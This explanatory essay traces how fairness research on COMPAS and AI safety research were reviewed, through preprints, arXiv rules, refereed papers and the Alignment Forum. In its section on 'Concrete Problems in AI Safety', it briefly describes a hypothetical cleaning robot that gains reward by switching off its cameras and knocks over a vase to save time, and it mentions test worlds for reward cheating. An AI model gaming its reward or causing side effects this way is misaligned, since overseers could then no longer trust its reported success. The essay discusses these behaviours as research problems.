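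Data & Society, a New York research institute that the technology scholar danah boyd founded in 2014, also wrote for officials. It produced short, plain-language introductions called "primers", including an early set on criminal justice, employment, housing and other subjects for a conference on data and civil rights in October 2014. Robyn Caplan, Joan Donovan, Lauren Hanson and Jeanna Matthews wrote "Algorithmic Accountability: A Primer" in April 2018 for a briefing held by a group of members of Congress. The primers mostly explained other people's findings, so mistakes in them were easier to trace than mistakes in original research, but they still depended on the institute's staff to choose fairly among those findings.

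### "Machine Bias" and the vendor's reply

COMPAS is a set of scores that the company Northpointe sold to courts and prisons. Defendants answer questions, and the software rates their risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Northpointe kept the calculation secret. ProPublica reported that judges had cited the scores in sentencing and one Wisconsin judge had overturned a plea deal after seeing a defendant's ratings.

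The reporters published their method, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), on the same day as the story, 23 May 2016. They used Florida's open-records law to obtain the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County. They kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 matches, 3.75 per cent were wrong. They counted a person as reoffending if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, and treated any score of 5 or more as "higher risk". The analysis of errors covered 7,214 people, and the table gives the figures for the two largest groups.

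| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Share rated higher risk, among those not arrested again (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Share rated low risk, among those arrested again (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Share arrested again, among those rated higher risk (predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

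ProPublica based its main claim of bias on false positive and false negative rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled higher risk.

ProPublica published "Machine Bias" without academic peer review, but it put the data online for anyone to download and included Northpointe's objection in the story. The reporters also disclosed that one of ProPublica's donors was a foundation that had developed a competing risk score.

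In July Northpointe published a full reply, *Response to ProPublica*, which analysed the same data and rejected the conclusion of racial bias. The company relied on the last row of the table, which shows that a higher-risk label was about equally reliable for both races. Statisticians call this property predictive parity, and Northpointe considered a test that had it fair. Northpointe also objected that ProPublica had made the score look less accurate by including people with less than two years of records. ProPublica answered in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that it had included them only in a method designed to allow for different lengths of time.

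### Why the measures conflict

Both sides had their numbers roughly right. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why they could both be right by writing down how the quantities in the table constrain one another. If *p* is the base rate, meaning the share of a group that reoffends, then

false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − predictive value) / predictive value × (1 − false negative rate).

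If two groups have the same predictive value and different base rates, they cannot also have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate.

In a hypothetical example, 100 of the 200 people in group A will reoffend, compared with 40 of the 200 in group B. A score has a predictive value of 60 per cent in both groups and misses 40 per cent of reoffenders in each.

| | Group A | Group B |
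|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 100 | 40 |
| Reoffenders rated high risk | 60 | 24 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 40 | 16 |
| Predictive value | 60 of 100 = 60% | 24 of 40 = 60% |
| False negative rate | 40 of 100 = 40% | 16 of 40 = 40% |
| False positive rate | 40 of 100 = 40% | 16 of 160 = 10% |

A non-reoffender in group A is four times as likely to get the high-risk label as one in group B. Cutting group A's false positive rate to 10 per cent would equalise the two rates, but only 10 non-reoffenders in group A could then get the label, and keeping the predictive value at 60 per cent would limit it to 15 reoffenders. The score would miss 85 per cent of group A's reoffenders. Raising group B's rate to 40 per cent is impossible at the same predictive value, because 64 non-reoffenders would get the label, so 96 reoffenders would have to get it too, and group B has only 40.

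Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that give a probability instead of a label. They set three conditions. The first, calibration, is that in each group, 30 per cent of people with a score of, say, 30 per cent should reoffend. The second is that people who reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who do not reoffend should too.

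The proof needs only a little algebra. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate *p*. If reoffenders average *y* and the others average *x*, then (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, which rearranges to *x* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*). Both groups must have the same *x* and *y*. When their base rates differ, that can happen only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, so the score must predict perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

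These results do not settle whether COMPAS was fair. Kleinberg and colleagues declined to recommend one definition over another, and the choice depends on what a court does with the score. Chouldechova (2017), in a revised version, considered a judge who gives everyone rated high risk a longer sentence. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between two groups is then the extra time multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. At ProPublica's rates, if a high-risk label added a year, Black defendants who did not reoffend would receive sentences about two and a half months longer, on average, than white defendants who did not reoffend. Where a high score brings treatment or support instead of punishment, the same gap could help the people with the label.

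The results also do not show that the gap ProPublica measured had to be as large as it was. If COMPAS had given both races the same predictive value and false negative rate, the different base rates alone would have made the Black false positive rate about 1.6 times the white one. The actual ratio was 1.9. ProPublica wrote in its article on the research, *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, that the formula "guarantees" that Black defendants would be wrongly labelled more often. The formula guarantees only that at least one of the two error rates differs, which need not be the false positive rate, as the attempted repair of group A shows.

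Researchers then asked how much of the conflict they could avoid. ProPublica reported that Chouldechova had reinterpreted the COMPAS scores so that they were wrong equally often for both races. The predictive value then rose from 63 to 69 per cent for Black defendants and stayed at 59 per cent for white defendants, so the two groups no longer had predictive parity. O'Neil wrote in *Two out of three "fairness" criteria can be satisfied* (2017) that a designer could at least achieve calibration and equalize one type of error rate between groups. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues confirmed this in *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017), but found it discouraging that any method that does so works no better than taking an existing score and replacing some of its predictions with random ones.

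All of this treats a new arrest as a new crime. *Study Indicates Racial Bias Skews Criminality Risk Assessment Tool*, in Criminal Legal News, quotes Laurel Eckhouse, a researcher at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, who wrote in 2017 that the tools' basic problem lay in data collected by the criminal justice system. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and the mathematics cannot separate that part from differences in conduct.

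### From the newsroom to the referees

Jon Kleinberg told ProPublica that he had heard about the dispute and hoped to repair the score. He and his co-authors downloaded the reporters' data, concluded that they could not repair the score, and posted their preprint in September 2016, four months after the story. Chouldechova posted hers in October. That month, a Stanford group led by Sam Corbett-Davies explained the conflict in The Washington Post (2016), before its own finding had appeared in a repository or at a conference. The group posted its preprint, *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), in January. A fourth group, which included Moritz Hardt, an organiser of the first FAT/ML workshop, proposed in October 2016 that error rates should be equal between groups.

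Refereed versions soon followed. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2017) published theirs in the proceedings of a theoretical computer science conference less than eight months after "Machine Bias".

| Date | What appeared | Who checked it beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | ProPublica's story, method and data | Newsroom editors |
| July 2016 | Northpointe's reply and ProPublica's answer | Each organisation checked its own |
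| September 2016 | Preprint by Kleinberg and colleagues | No referees |
| October 2016 | First preprint by Chouldechova; article in The Washington Post | No referees; newspaper editors |
| January 2017 | Conference paper by Kleinberg and colleagues | Conference referees |
| February 2017 | Revised preprint by Chouldechova | No referees |
| June 2017 | Chouldechova's article in the journal *Big Data* | Journal referees |
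| December 2017 | Conference paper by Pleiss and colleagues | Conference referees |

Chouldechova corrected at least one mistake between October 2016 and February 2017. In October she wrote that a calibrated score automatically has the same predictive value in every group (predictive parity) once a court draws a line between low and high risk. That is wrong, because two groups can have different mixes of scores above the line. By February she had separated the two properties and explained the difference. Her main conclusion still held, since the equation needs only predictive parity. She also answered critics who thought ProPublica had drawn its line too low, by showing that the gap in error rates remained at a cutoff of 7.

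Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found another mistake, which had lasted three years. ProPublica had applied its two-year limit to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did, so the files that other researchers used most contained too many reoffenders. This inflated the base rates and predictive values, including the 51 and 39 per cent that Chouldechova quoted. It barely changed the error rates in ProPublica's headline, because the false positive rate is calculated only from people who did not reoffend and the false negative rate only from people who did. The referees of the many papers that used the data had missed the mistake. Barenstein could find it because ProPublica had released the data.

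Northpointe, the vendor of COMPAS, also disputed peer-reviewed research on the tool. In January 2018 the journal *Science Advances* published a study of how accurately COMPAS predicts reoffending. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, Northpointe objected to the study's description of the risk score as using 137 inputs. It said most of them measured a defendant's needs and were not used in the prediction. Outsiders could not check this directly because the calculation was still secret.

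Courts and agencies acted before refereed work appeared. In July 2016, less than two months after ProPublica's story, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the use of COMPAS in sentencing, and The Washington Post noted that the judges had cited the controversy in their ruling. In January 2017 the Wisconsin State Public Defender published a summary of ProPublica's report on the preprints, saying that new research supported a racial bias challenge to COMPAS. According to *The Biased Algorithm* (2019), an article in a Georgetown law journal, ProPublica had started the public debate about such tools, and more than 100 legal and civil rights organisations had since signed a statement of concern. Broward County's officials told ProPublica at the end of 2016 that neither the story nor the research had changed how they used the scores.

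## Preprints, technical reports and refereed papers in AI safety

The main preprints in the COMPAS dispute went to conference or journal referees within about a year. Many AI safety preprints did too, but some of the field's best-known papers were never refereed. For those papers, arXiv's moderators were the only outsiders certain to have looked at the text before it became public.

### What arXiv checks

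The arXiv moderators are volunteers who hold the highest degree in their subject. They check that a submission fits its chosen category and has the form of a scholarly paper, with proper sections, references and a neutral tone. They can refuse work that they find unoriginal, plagiarised or in need of heavy revision, and they may turn away course projects and research proposals, but arXiv tells authors that it cannot give them feedback. Moderators do not check proofs or rerun experiments, so acceptance does not certify that a paper is correct.

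Once arXiv announces a paper, it stays in the record. Authors can change it by posting a replacement, which becomes a new version under the same identifier, according to arXiv's *Policies for specific content types*. Older versions stay online, so researchers can cite the exact version they read.

arXiv became stricter in October 2025. Under *Attention Authors* (2025), a notice to computer scientists, a review article or position paper must pass peer review at a journal or conference before arXiv will consider it. A review article surveys other people's work, and a position paper argues for a view. 404 Media, a technology news site, quoted arXiv as saying that it now received hundreds of review articles a month and that AI tools had made such papers quick to write. arXiv presented the change as firmer enforcement of old rules. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, neither type had ever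 been an official category, and moderators had let them in at their discretion. Ordinary research papers are unaffected.

Some authors can deposit their papers elsewhere. The Stanford Digital Repository responded by inviting Stanford's computer scientists to deposit such papers there and receive a permanent identifier. Independent researchers, of whom AI safety has had many, have no university archive to use.

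Two later arXiv rules apply more widely. In May 2026 404 Media reported a one-year ban for authors whose papers show beyond doubt that they did not check AI-written text, for example by citing works that do not exist. Since 1 October 2026 arXiv has also limited each author to two new submissions a month. Boboris (2026) calls this limit a stopgap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, which reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026.

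The 2025 rule would have applied to surveys and research agendas, which AI safety researchers used a great deal. "AGI Safety Literature Review" (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) was also accepted by a refereed conference, so it could still be posted today with proof of acceptance, whereas "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had no such proof.

### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was written by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google, John Schulman of OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford and Paul Christiano of Berkeley. It proposed problems that machine learning researchers could study on the systems they already had, and it reported no new experiments.

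The paper explains its five problems through an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

- It knocks over a vase because going round it would take longer.
- It earns a reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its cameras.
- It should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it cannot ask a person about every object.
- It tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
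- It learns habits in an office that are dangerous on a factory floor.

For each problem in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and his co-authors reviewed earlier work, suggested approaches and proposed experiments. To study side effects, such as a robot knocking over a vase, they suggested building a simple simulated world with a goal, such as moving a block, and fragile objects in the way. Researchers could then test whether a program learned to avoid the objects without being told to. In 2017, DeepMind's safety team built a set of small test worlds along these lines, "AI Safety Gridworlds", with separate tests for side effects, cheating on the reward and changed conditions.

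"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 research agenda, never appeared in a journal or conference proceedings. Its six authors had little reason to publish it there. Most of them worked in companies, where promotion did not depend on such publication, and the large machine learning conferences had no track for research agendas at the time. ICML, one of the largest, started a position paper track in 2024. Referees would also have had less to test than in an ordinary paper. They could have asked whether the literature review was fair and whether the five problems were distinct, but the value of an agenda depends mainly on whether other people find it useful.

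By 2026 Google Scholar listed about 5,000 works that cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". In December 2017 the annual review of safety research on the Effective Altruism Forum counted about 95 papers from that year that addressed its problems. These figures are good evidence of influence but not of quality. A paper on robot navigation can cite "Concrete Problems" in its first sentence without otherwise drawing on it. A year later the same reviewer remarked that weak papers might raise the citation count of "Concrete Problems" while using up scarce funding.

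### A refereed paper and a preprint

Amodei and Christiano also worked together on "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind. They and four co-authors posted it on arXiv in June 2017 and presented it at NIPS that December. It dealt with the third of the robot's difficulties, how people can guide a system when they cannot judge everything it does. The method has three steps, which run at the same time:

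1. A program acts in a simulated world or a video game.
2. A person watches pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picks the one that looks closer to the desired behaviour.
3. A second program learns to predict those choices by giving every moment a numerical reward, and the first program adjusts its behaviour to earn more of it.

If the predicted rewards over two clips add up to *A* and *B*, the model assumes that a person will prefer the first clip with probability

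*e*^*A* / (*e*^*A* + *e*^*B*).

With totals of 3 and 2, for instance, the probability is about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the reward predictor until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The researchers reported that the method worked on Atari games and simulated robots even though people judged less than 1 per cent of what the program did. One simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour.

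This work was easy to referee because it had a method, baselines and results that others could try to reproduce. NIPS used double-blind review and, unlike FAT*, published the anonymous reviews of accepted papers, so readers could see the referees' doubts.

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei posted "AI safety via debate" from OpenAI in May 2018, and it remained a preprint. They proposed that two AI systems should argue over a question in short turns while a person judges which has been more honest and useful. They hoped that a person could spot a lie once an opponent pointed it out, even if the person could not have answered the question alone. They supported this with an analogy from the theory of computation. A judge with limited time who receives a single answer with its supporting evidence can settle a class of questions called NP. If both debaters play perfectly, the same judge can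 settle a class called PSPACE, which mathematicians believe to be much larger.

The paper's experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that could see only a few pixels of each image, and two debaters took turns revealing pixels to support rival answers. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four. Irving and his co-authors acknowledged that these results do not answer the main question, which is whether people can judge debates well between systems cleverer than they are. In 2019 Irving and Amanda Askell proposed experiments with human debaters in "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists", which appeared in *Distill*, a refereed online journal.

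Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano wrote three AI safety papers with different colleagues within two years, and only one was refereed. The kind of work seems to explain this better than any hostility to peer review. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" presented a new training method with measured results, which suited NIPS. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a research agenda, and "AI Safety via Debate", a largely theoretical proposal, suited it less and could reach the same readers through arXiv the next day.

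### Reports and research posts

MIRI set out its programme in a technical report at the end of 2014. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein described six research topics under three headings: how to build a system that reliably pursues its goals, how to make it tolerate its designers' mistakes, and how to teach it what people value. The report became a chapter in an academic book in 2017. "Logical Induction", MIRI's best-known theoretical result of the period, went on arXiv in full in 2016, and a short version appeared the next year at a small refereed conference on reasoning and knowledge.

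By 2018 MIRI was not writing up much of its new work even as technical reports. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) lists reading for each research area. The introductory reading is largely papers, while the examples of recent work are mostly forum posts, such as "An Untrollable Mathematician" and "The Happy Dance Problem".

Each year, a senior MIRI researcher also scored the institute's progress in each research area from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable") and compared the scores with predictions made beforehand. Research on how a system can model a world larger than itself scored 5 in both 2015 and 2016, and 2 in 2017. MIRI had just regrouped its research areas, and it warned that the new groups made its 2016 predictions look more accurate than they had been, because two large errors in opposite directions now cancelled out. The people who had done the work assigned the scores,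 which left out anything that MIRI did not expect to publish soon.

The same post shows why web pages can be hard to cite. In November 2018 MIRI replaced the term "naturalized world-models" with "embedded world-models" and edited the post to match. A dated note at the top discloses the change, but a reader who had quoted the old heading that spring would no longer find it in the list. arXiv would have kept both versions.

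The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford published longer reports for wider audiences. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (February 2018) had 26 authors from several universities, OpenAI and other organisations, and grew out of a workshop in Oxford a year earlier. Coauthors from different places can catch each other's mistakes, but they are not independent referees. The report also went on arXiv, which preserves its text. Allan Dafoe's "AI Governance: A Research Agenda" appeared that August on the institute's own website. The institute closed in April 2024, so such documents will stay at their old addresses only as long as someone maintains an archived site.

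OpenAI and DeepMind published some of their analysis as blog posts. "AI and Compute" (May 2018), by OpenAI's Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, estimated that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs was doubling every three to four months. In November 2019 OpenAI added an analysis of earlier decades to the same page. DeepMind's safety team published its general account of the field, "Building safe artificial intelligence", on Medium. Colleagues presumably read these posts in draft, but readers could not find out who had done so or whether any of them had objected. Both companies have since moved their websites, so many old references depend on redirects.

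### One year's output, 2018

The annual review on the Effective Altruism Forum gives a fairly full record of what safety researchers produced in a year. Its December 2018 edition ends with a list of 142 works, mostly from the preceding twelve months, and nearly every entry has a web address. The table sorts the entries by where that address leads.

| Where the link leads | Works | Share |
|---|---|---|
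| arXiv | 58 | 41% |
| Other paper archives, such as SSRN and PhilSci-Archive | 11 | 8% |
| Journal, conference proceedings or academic reference work | 21 | 15% |
| Paper or report on an author's or organisation's site, or in a shared folder | 15 | 11% |
| Blog post, newsletter or other web page | 20 | 14% |
| LessWrong or the Alignment Forum | 10 | 7% |
| A book, an economics paper from 1974 and five entries without a link | 7 | 5% |

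Classifying papers by web address understates how many were refereed, because the reviewer usually linked to the free copy of a paper even when a conference had accepted it. At least 20 of the 58 arXiv papers appeared in refereed conference proceedings between 2016 and 2019, including "Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations" at FAT* in 2019. Counting these raises the refereed share from 15 to at least 29 per cent. The true share is probably higher, since some of the papers in the other archives later came out in journals.

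The list gives too little weight to forum posts, because the reviewer concentrated on papers, which are easier to judge, and counted a series of posts as one entry however long it was. It also leans towards organisations that accept donations. When a reader asked why *Distill* was missing, the reviewer replied that there had not been enough time, especially for work from outside such organisations. In the comments, the director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge added 14 of the centre's publications, including one in *Nature*. The list also includes papers on nuclear war and asteroids, and machine learning papers with only a loose connection to safety.

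Even with generous allowance for these faults, arXiv was the most common place to find safety research. The previous year's edition supports this, since more than half of its links lead to arXiv, though that list is shorter and contains more old works.

Where a paper was published depended largely on its subject. Nearly all of the 15 journal articles in the 2018 list dealt with ethics, strategy or catastrophic risks in general, and only one was a technical survey of machine learning. Philosophers and policy researchers, like the law professors at FAT*, had university careers to consider. They also had a new refereed venue, the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. It first met in February 2018, the same month as FAT*, and three papers on the list came from that meeting.

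The reviewer called seven of the listed works "an excellent paper". Five of the links lead to arXiv, including those for "AI safety via debate" and "AI Safety Gridworlds", and one leads to a working paper in a shared folder. The seventh work is a survey in *Nature* of what people around the world think a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable accident. One of the arXiv preprints, on why a person's actions alone do not reveal what they want, was also a NeurIPS paper that month. For someone deciding where to give money, refereeing had little to do with which work seemed best.

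### What the reviewer thought of the field's habits

The reviewer, who worked in finance and wrote for donors, had a practical interest in whether outsiders could read and judge safety research. In the 2017 edition, the reviewer criticised MIRI for citing forum posts among its main achievements of the year, and argued that even people who give little weight to peer review should want results written up as papers, because donors and newcomers cannot otherwise evaluate them. The reviewer declined to assess the posts until they were on arXiv, so a preprint counted as finished work even without a referee's approval.

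The 2018 edition called conventional peer review "extremely bad" at dealing with poor safety research. Money and respectability had drawn new people to the field, and the reviewer complained of many papers that proposed only that machine learning be used to learn ethics. Most scientists ignore weak work. The reviewer doubted that this was efficient, since every reader then has to discover the weakness separately, and described learning only by chance that respected colleagues thought little of a paper the reviewer had admired. A good public review would have told everyone at once, which is an argument for certifying papers, though not for leaving certification to journals.

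The reviewer was also concerned about access. They preferred free papers to paywalled journal articles and did not think a journal's prestige justified losing readers. Computer science papers were generally readily available on arXiv, but some strategy papers were hard to get, and several organisations had failed to put their own publications on their websites. MIRI's decision that November to keep most of its results private made the reviewer's task even harder.

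The annual review was also a check on papers after publication, and a more useful one than most papers ever receive. It covered dozens of works, gave reasons, and disclosed the reviewer's friendships with staff at many of the organisations. The reviewer, working alone and with a full-time job, had not generally checked the proofs and took the reported experiments on trust. Ten organisations saw drafts of the passages about them, which helps accuracy but may also soften criticism. After publication, one of them asked for its section to be removed, and the reviewer reluctantly agreed, though a journal editor would have been in a stronger position to refuse.

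### A sample from 2026

In 2026, two social science doctoral students posted a more recent list on LessWrong and asked for corrections. It contains 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025, by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. To compile it, they started from landmark papers and looked for more on the social network X, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and Google Scholar. They then compared the result with four reading lists, including those of a Harvard course and a textbook.

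The newer study examined who writes with whom and did not sort papers by outlet, so its sample cannot show whether the refereed share has risen since 2018. It does show a change in who publishes. The 2018 review gave most of its space to nonprofit institutes and university centres. In the newer sample, the three largest contributors were OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, which did not exist in 2018. Their staff wrote mostly with one another, and universities had more of the links between groups.

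The students still described safety as "a fast-moving field of posts and preprints", and gave that as one reason for not using citation counts, which are hard to compare when papers are so new. Their method favours work that people on the forums already regard as important. Owain Evans, a safety researcher, suggested a much larger sample with a lower bar for quality, to see whether the results held. Another commenter estimated that training programmes pairing newcomers with established researchers had alone produced 400 to 500 papers, many of them missing from the 200.

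## Blogs, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum as a form of review

AI safety researchers who bypassed referees still received criticism, much of it in public comments on blogs, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. In 2018 the team that built the Alignment Forum argued that readers commenting on a post could review research better than journals did.

### From LessWrong to the Alignment Forum

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 as a site for essays on how to reason well. AI came up often, because Yudkowsky was already working on its dangers. Activity fell in the middle of the 2010s, before the site relaunched.

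Around 2015 MIRI opened a smaller site, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, for the mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions. In *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, Raymond Arnold explained why he and the other LessWrong developers wanted to replace it. Its design made it hard to maintain and hard for new researchers to join. It also covered only one approach to safety, and they wanted people with different approaches to talk to each other.

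Paul Christiano developed one of the other approaches over several years of posts on a blog called AI Alignment. His main proposal, iterated amplification, starts with a person who answers a hard question by splitting it up and giving the parts to copies of an AI assistant. Trainers then teach a new assistant to imitate the whole team on its own. The person repeats the process with the new assistant, and Christiano hoped that with each round the assistant would become more capable and still do what the person wanted.

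Anyone following AI alignment research had to read LessWrong, MIRI's forum, Christiano's blog, and the blogs of OpenAI and DeepMind. The LessWrong team counted 50 to 100 people in the field and thought none of these sites suited a discussion among them. According to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry, the team announced a test version of a new site, the AI Alignment Forum, on 10 July 2018 and launched it that October. Oliver Habryka, the lead developer, wrote in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* that the team was importing everything from MIRI's forum and redirecting its old links.

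The Forum opened with three series of posts. Two MIRI researchers wrote "Embedded Agency", Rohin Shah of the Center for Human-Compatible AI compiled "Value Learning", and Christiano collected his own posts as "Iterated Amplification".

### The rules at launch

FAT* selected individual papers, whereas the Alignment Forum selected members, who could then publish anything without asking an editor. Its 50 to 100 members came from MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the university centres at Oxford and Berkeley, Open Philanthropy, and their collaborators. The forum's team planned to let one person each at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and the Berkeley centre invite new members, and it expected the membership to grow slowly.

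Anyone could read the Forum and reply to its posts through the copies on LessWrong. Suppose a member's post proposed a penalty to stop robots causing side effects. A graduate student with no connection to these organisations could read it on LessWrong and comment that the penalty would also stop a robot from preventing an accident.

1. Her comment appears on LessWrong at once, but not on the Forum.
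2. LessWrong users vote on it. Their votes change her LessWrong karma and have no effect on the Forum.
3. A Forum member thinks the point is a good one and promotes the comment, which then appears on the Forum under her name. During the test period only an administrator could do this.
4. Members reply and vote, which gives her a separate Forum karma score. She keeps control of her text and can answer members' replies to it.
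5. If members promote her comments often and she earns a lot of Forum karma, the software recommends her to the moderators.
6. The moderators decide whether to invite her.

During the test period, people whose comments were promoted could also vote on the Forum, though not necessarily post there. LessWrong displayed both karma scores, while the Forum displayed only its own. Arnold expected Forum karma to better reflect what technical researchers thought. A high score was the nearest thing the Forum had to certification. A stranger could see from it that some specialists liked a post, but not why they liked it or whether any of them had checked it.

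The team also asked the people it had invited to the test version how often they would like to see each kind of post on a site with one new post a day, and 34 replied. A score of 2 meant once every three or four months, 4 meant once every week or two, and 5 meant a third of all posts.

| Kind of post | Average score |
|---|---|
| New theoretical research on alignment | 4.4 |
| New machine learning research on alignment | 4.2 |
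| Informal discussion of research methods and assumptions | 4.1 |
| Clearer explanations or summaries of earlier research | 3.7 |
| Formal work with a doubtful link to alignment | 3.5 |
| Informal discussion of basic questions about advanced AI | 3.3 |
| Technical ideas unrelated to alignment | 2.2 |
| Ordinary forecasting of artificial general intelligence | 2.2 |

The list had no entry for reviews of existing work, so the answers cannot show whether members wanted any. The same 34 people predicted that together they would write about one post and 3.2 comments a day, or roughly three comments per post, including the author's own replies. Other members and LessWrong users would add more comments, but a comment may be a single sentence.

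Few of the 34 respondents minded sharing their discussions with the public. They were asked whether the link with LessWrong would make them contribute more or less, on a scale from 0 to 6 where 3 meant no difference. The average answer was 3.7, and only one respondent chose a number below 3.

### The case for a forum over a journal

The founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal. They gave a short argument for building a website instead:

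1. To solve the alignment problem, many researchers from organisations with different approaches have to work together, and for that they need shared standards and methods.
2. An online forum can review work much faster and more comprehensively than a conference or a journal can.
3. A forum was therefore the better use of the founders' effort.

The field needed shared standards, since its main groups used different vocabularies and disagreed about which problems mattered, but several years later the Alignment Forum had not produced them. Around the start of 2023, a long argument followed a LessWrong post called *Review AI Alignment posts to help figure out how to make a proper AI Alignment review*. Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of new research, said there that work might be uncontroversial only within particular clusters of researchers, such as Yudkowsky's circle or the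 supporters of debate and amplification. In his view, people often accepted the technical claims but disagreed about whether the work helped. Another participant thought that long published dialogues between MIRI and its critics had informed many readers but had not changed the debaters' minds. A journal might have done no better, and one advocate of more reviewing conceded that academic review does not settle such disagreements either.

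The founders' case for speed was well founded, since a post can draw a useful objection within hours. A participant in the 2023 argument said that a four-month turnaround counted as good at refereed venues. FAT* took six weeks in 2018, so the gap can be smaller, but no conference can review a paper on the day its author finishes it.

Any number of people can comment on a post, and they can go on for years, whereas referees stop once the editor has decided. But no editor assigns anyone to read a post, so readers can ignore a dull one, while a programme committee has to find reviewers even for a dull paper.

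Votes do not substitute for review, because a vote takes one click and doesn't show why the voter approved. Early votes can also influence later ones. In a 2013 experiment on a news discussion site, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave randomly chosen comments one artificial upvote, and those comments finished with scores 25 per cent higher on average. Specialists may be harder to sway than news readers, but LessWrong gives more weight to the votes of users with more karma, which favours the opinions of established users.

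Reviewers on the Forum also shared many assumptions. The first members came by invitation from a few organisations, and members' votes brought in later ones. An outsider who thought the whole programme was based on a mistake would have struggled to earn the karma needed to join. The graduate student with the side-effects objection would have done better, because she accepted the research question and disputed only a proposed answer to it.

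Shah also said that commenters on the two sites did not seem very good at engaging with details, and that most did not know enough machine learning to judge the details of a paper in that field. Another participant divided review into judging whether work is worth doing and judging whether it is done well, and thought the forums had plenty of the first and little of the second. Shah replied that academic referees usually do the opposite, quickly confirming that a paper is new and addresses a recognised problem and spending most of their effort on the details.

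Refereeing has serious faults of its own, and the most careful measurement of them comes from NeurIPS, the conference that FAT/ML met alongside. In 2021 NeurIPS sent 10 per cent of its submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about whether to accept 23 per cent of those papers. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) estimate that rerunning the process would change about half of the list of accepted papers, much as in a 2014 experiment.

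The two figures are consistent because the conference accepted only about a quarter of its submissions. If two committees each accept 25 of 100 papers and disagree on 23, each has accepted 11 or 12 papers that the other rejected. Committees choosing at random would have disagreed on 37 or 38, so the referees did better than chance, but an author with a good paper still needed luck to get it accepted.

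The experiment measured decisions, so it cannot show how many errors the referees caught. Nobody appears to have run a similar test on the Forum, such as showing the same posts to two separate groups of members, so the founders' claim that a forum reviews more comprehensively has never been tested directly. Readers probably examined the most popular posts more thoroughly than three referees would have, and many of the others less thoroughly.

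AI safety was a large enough field for its own conference. The first FAT*, the fairness conference, managed with a committee of 46, and the Alignment Forum started with at least as many members. But a conference would have taken more work than a forum, and most safety researchers had employers or donors who did not ask for refereed papers.

The founders' choice to use a forum caused more problems for outsiders than for members. Library databases index journals and proceedings but not normally forum posts, so a scholar searching them for work on a topic would miss the posts. Posts were also as hard to cite as other web pages. Some authors avoided much of this by also posting their work on arXiv.

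The Forum also had advantages that were hard for a journal to match. Readers could see the objections to a post, who made them and how the author answered, whereas the reviews of a FAT* paper stayed hidden. The founders welcomed any idea a researcher would mention to a colleague or raise at a workshop. Referees would reject a two-page idea as unfinished, but a comment on it might save its author months of wasted work. The Forum's readers also knew the subject. Participants in the 2023 argument complained that refereed venues had few reviewers who understood alignment, and a journal had rejected one of MIRI's papers on decision theory.

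Some of the best reviewing happened off the Forum. Shah said that he mostly found papers more promising than LessWrong posts and sent his comments on them to the authors privately. Making those comments public might take ten times the work, because he would have to write for readers with very different backgrounds and hold himself to a higher standard.

### Two series of posts

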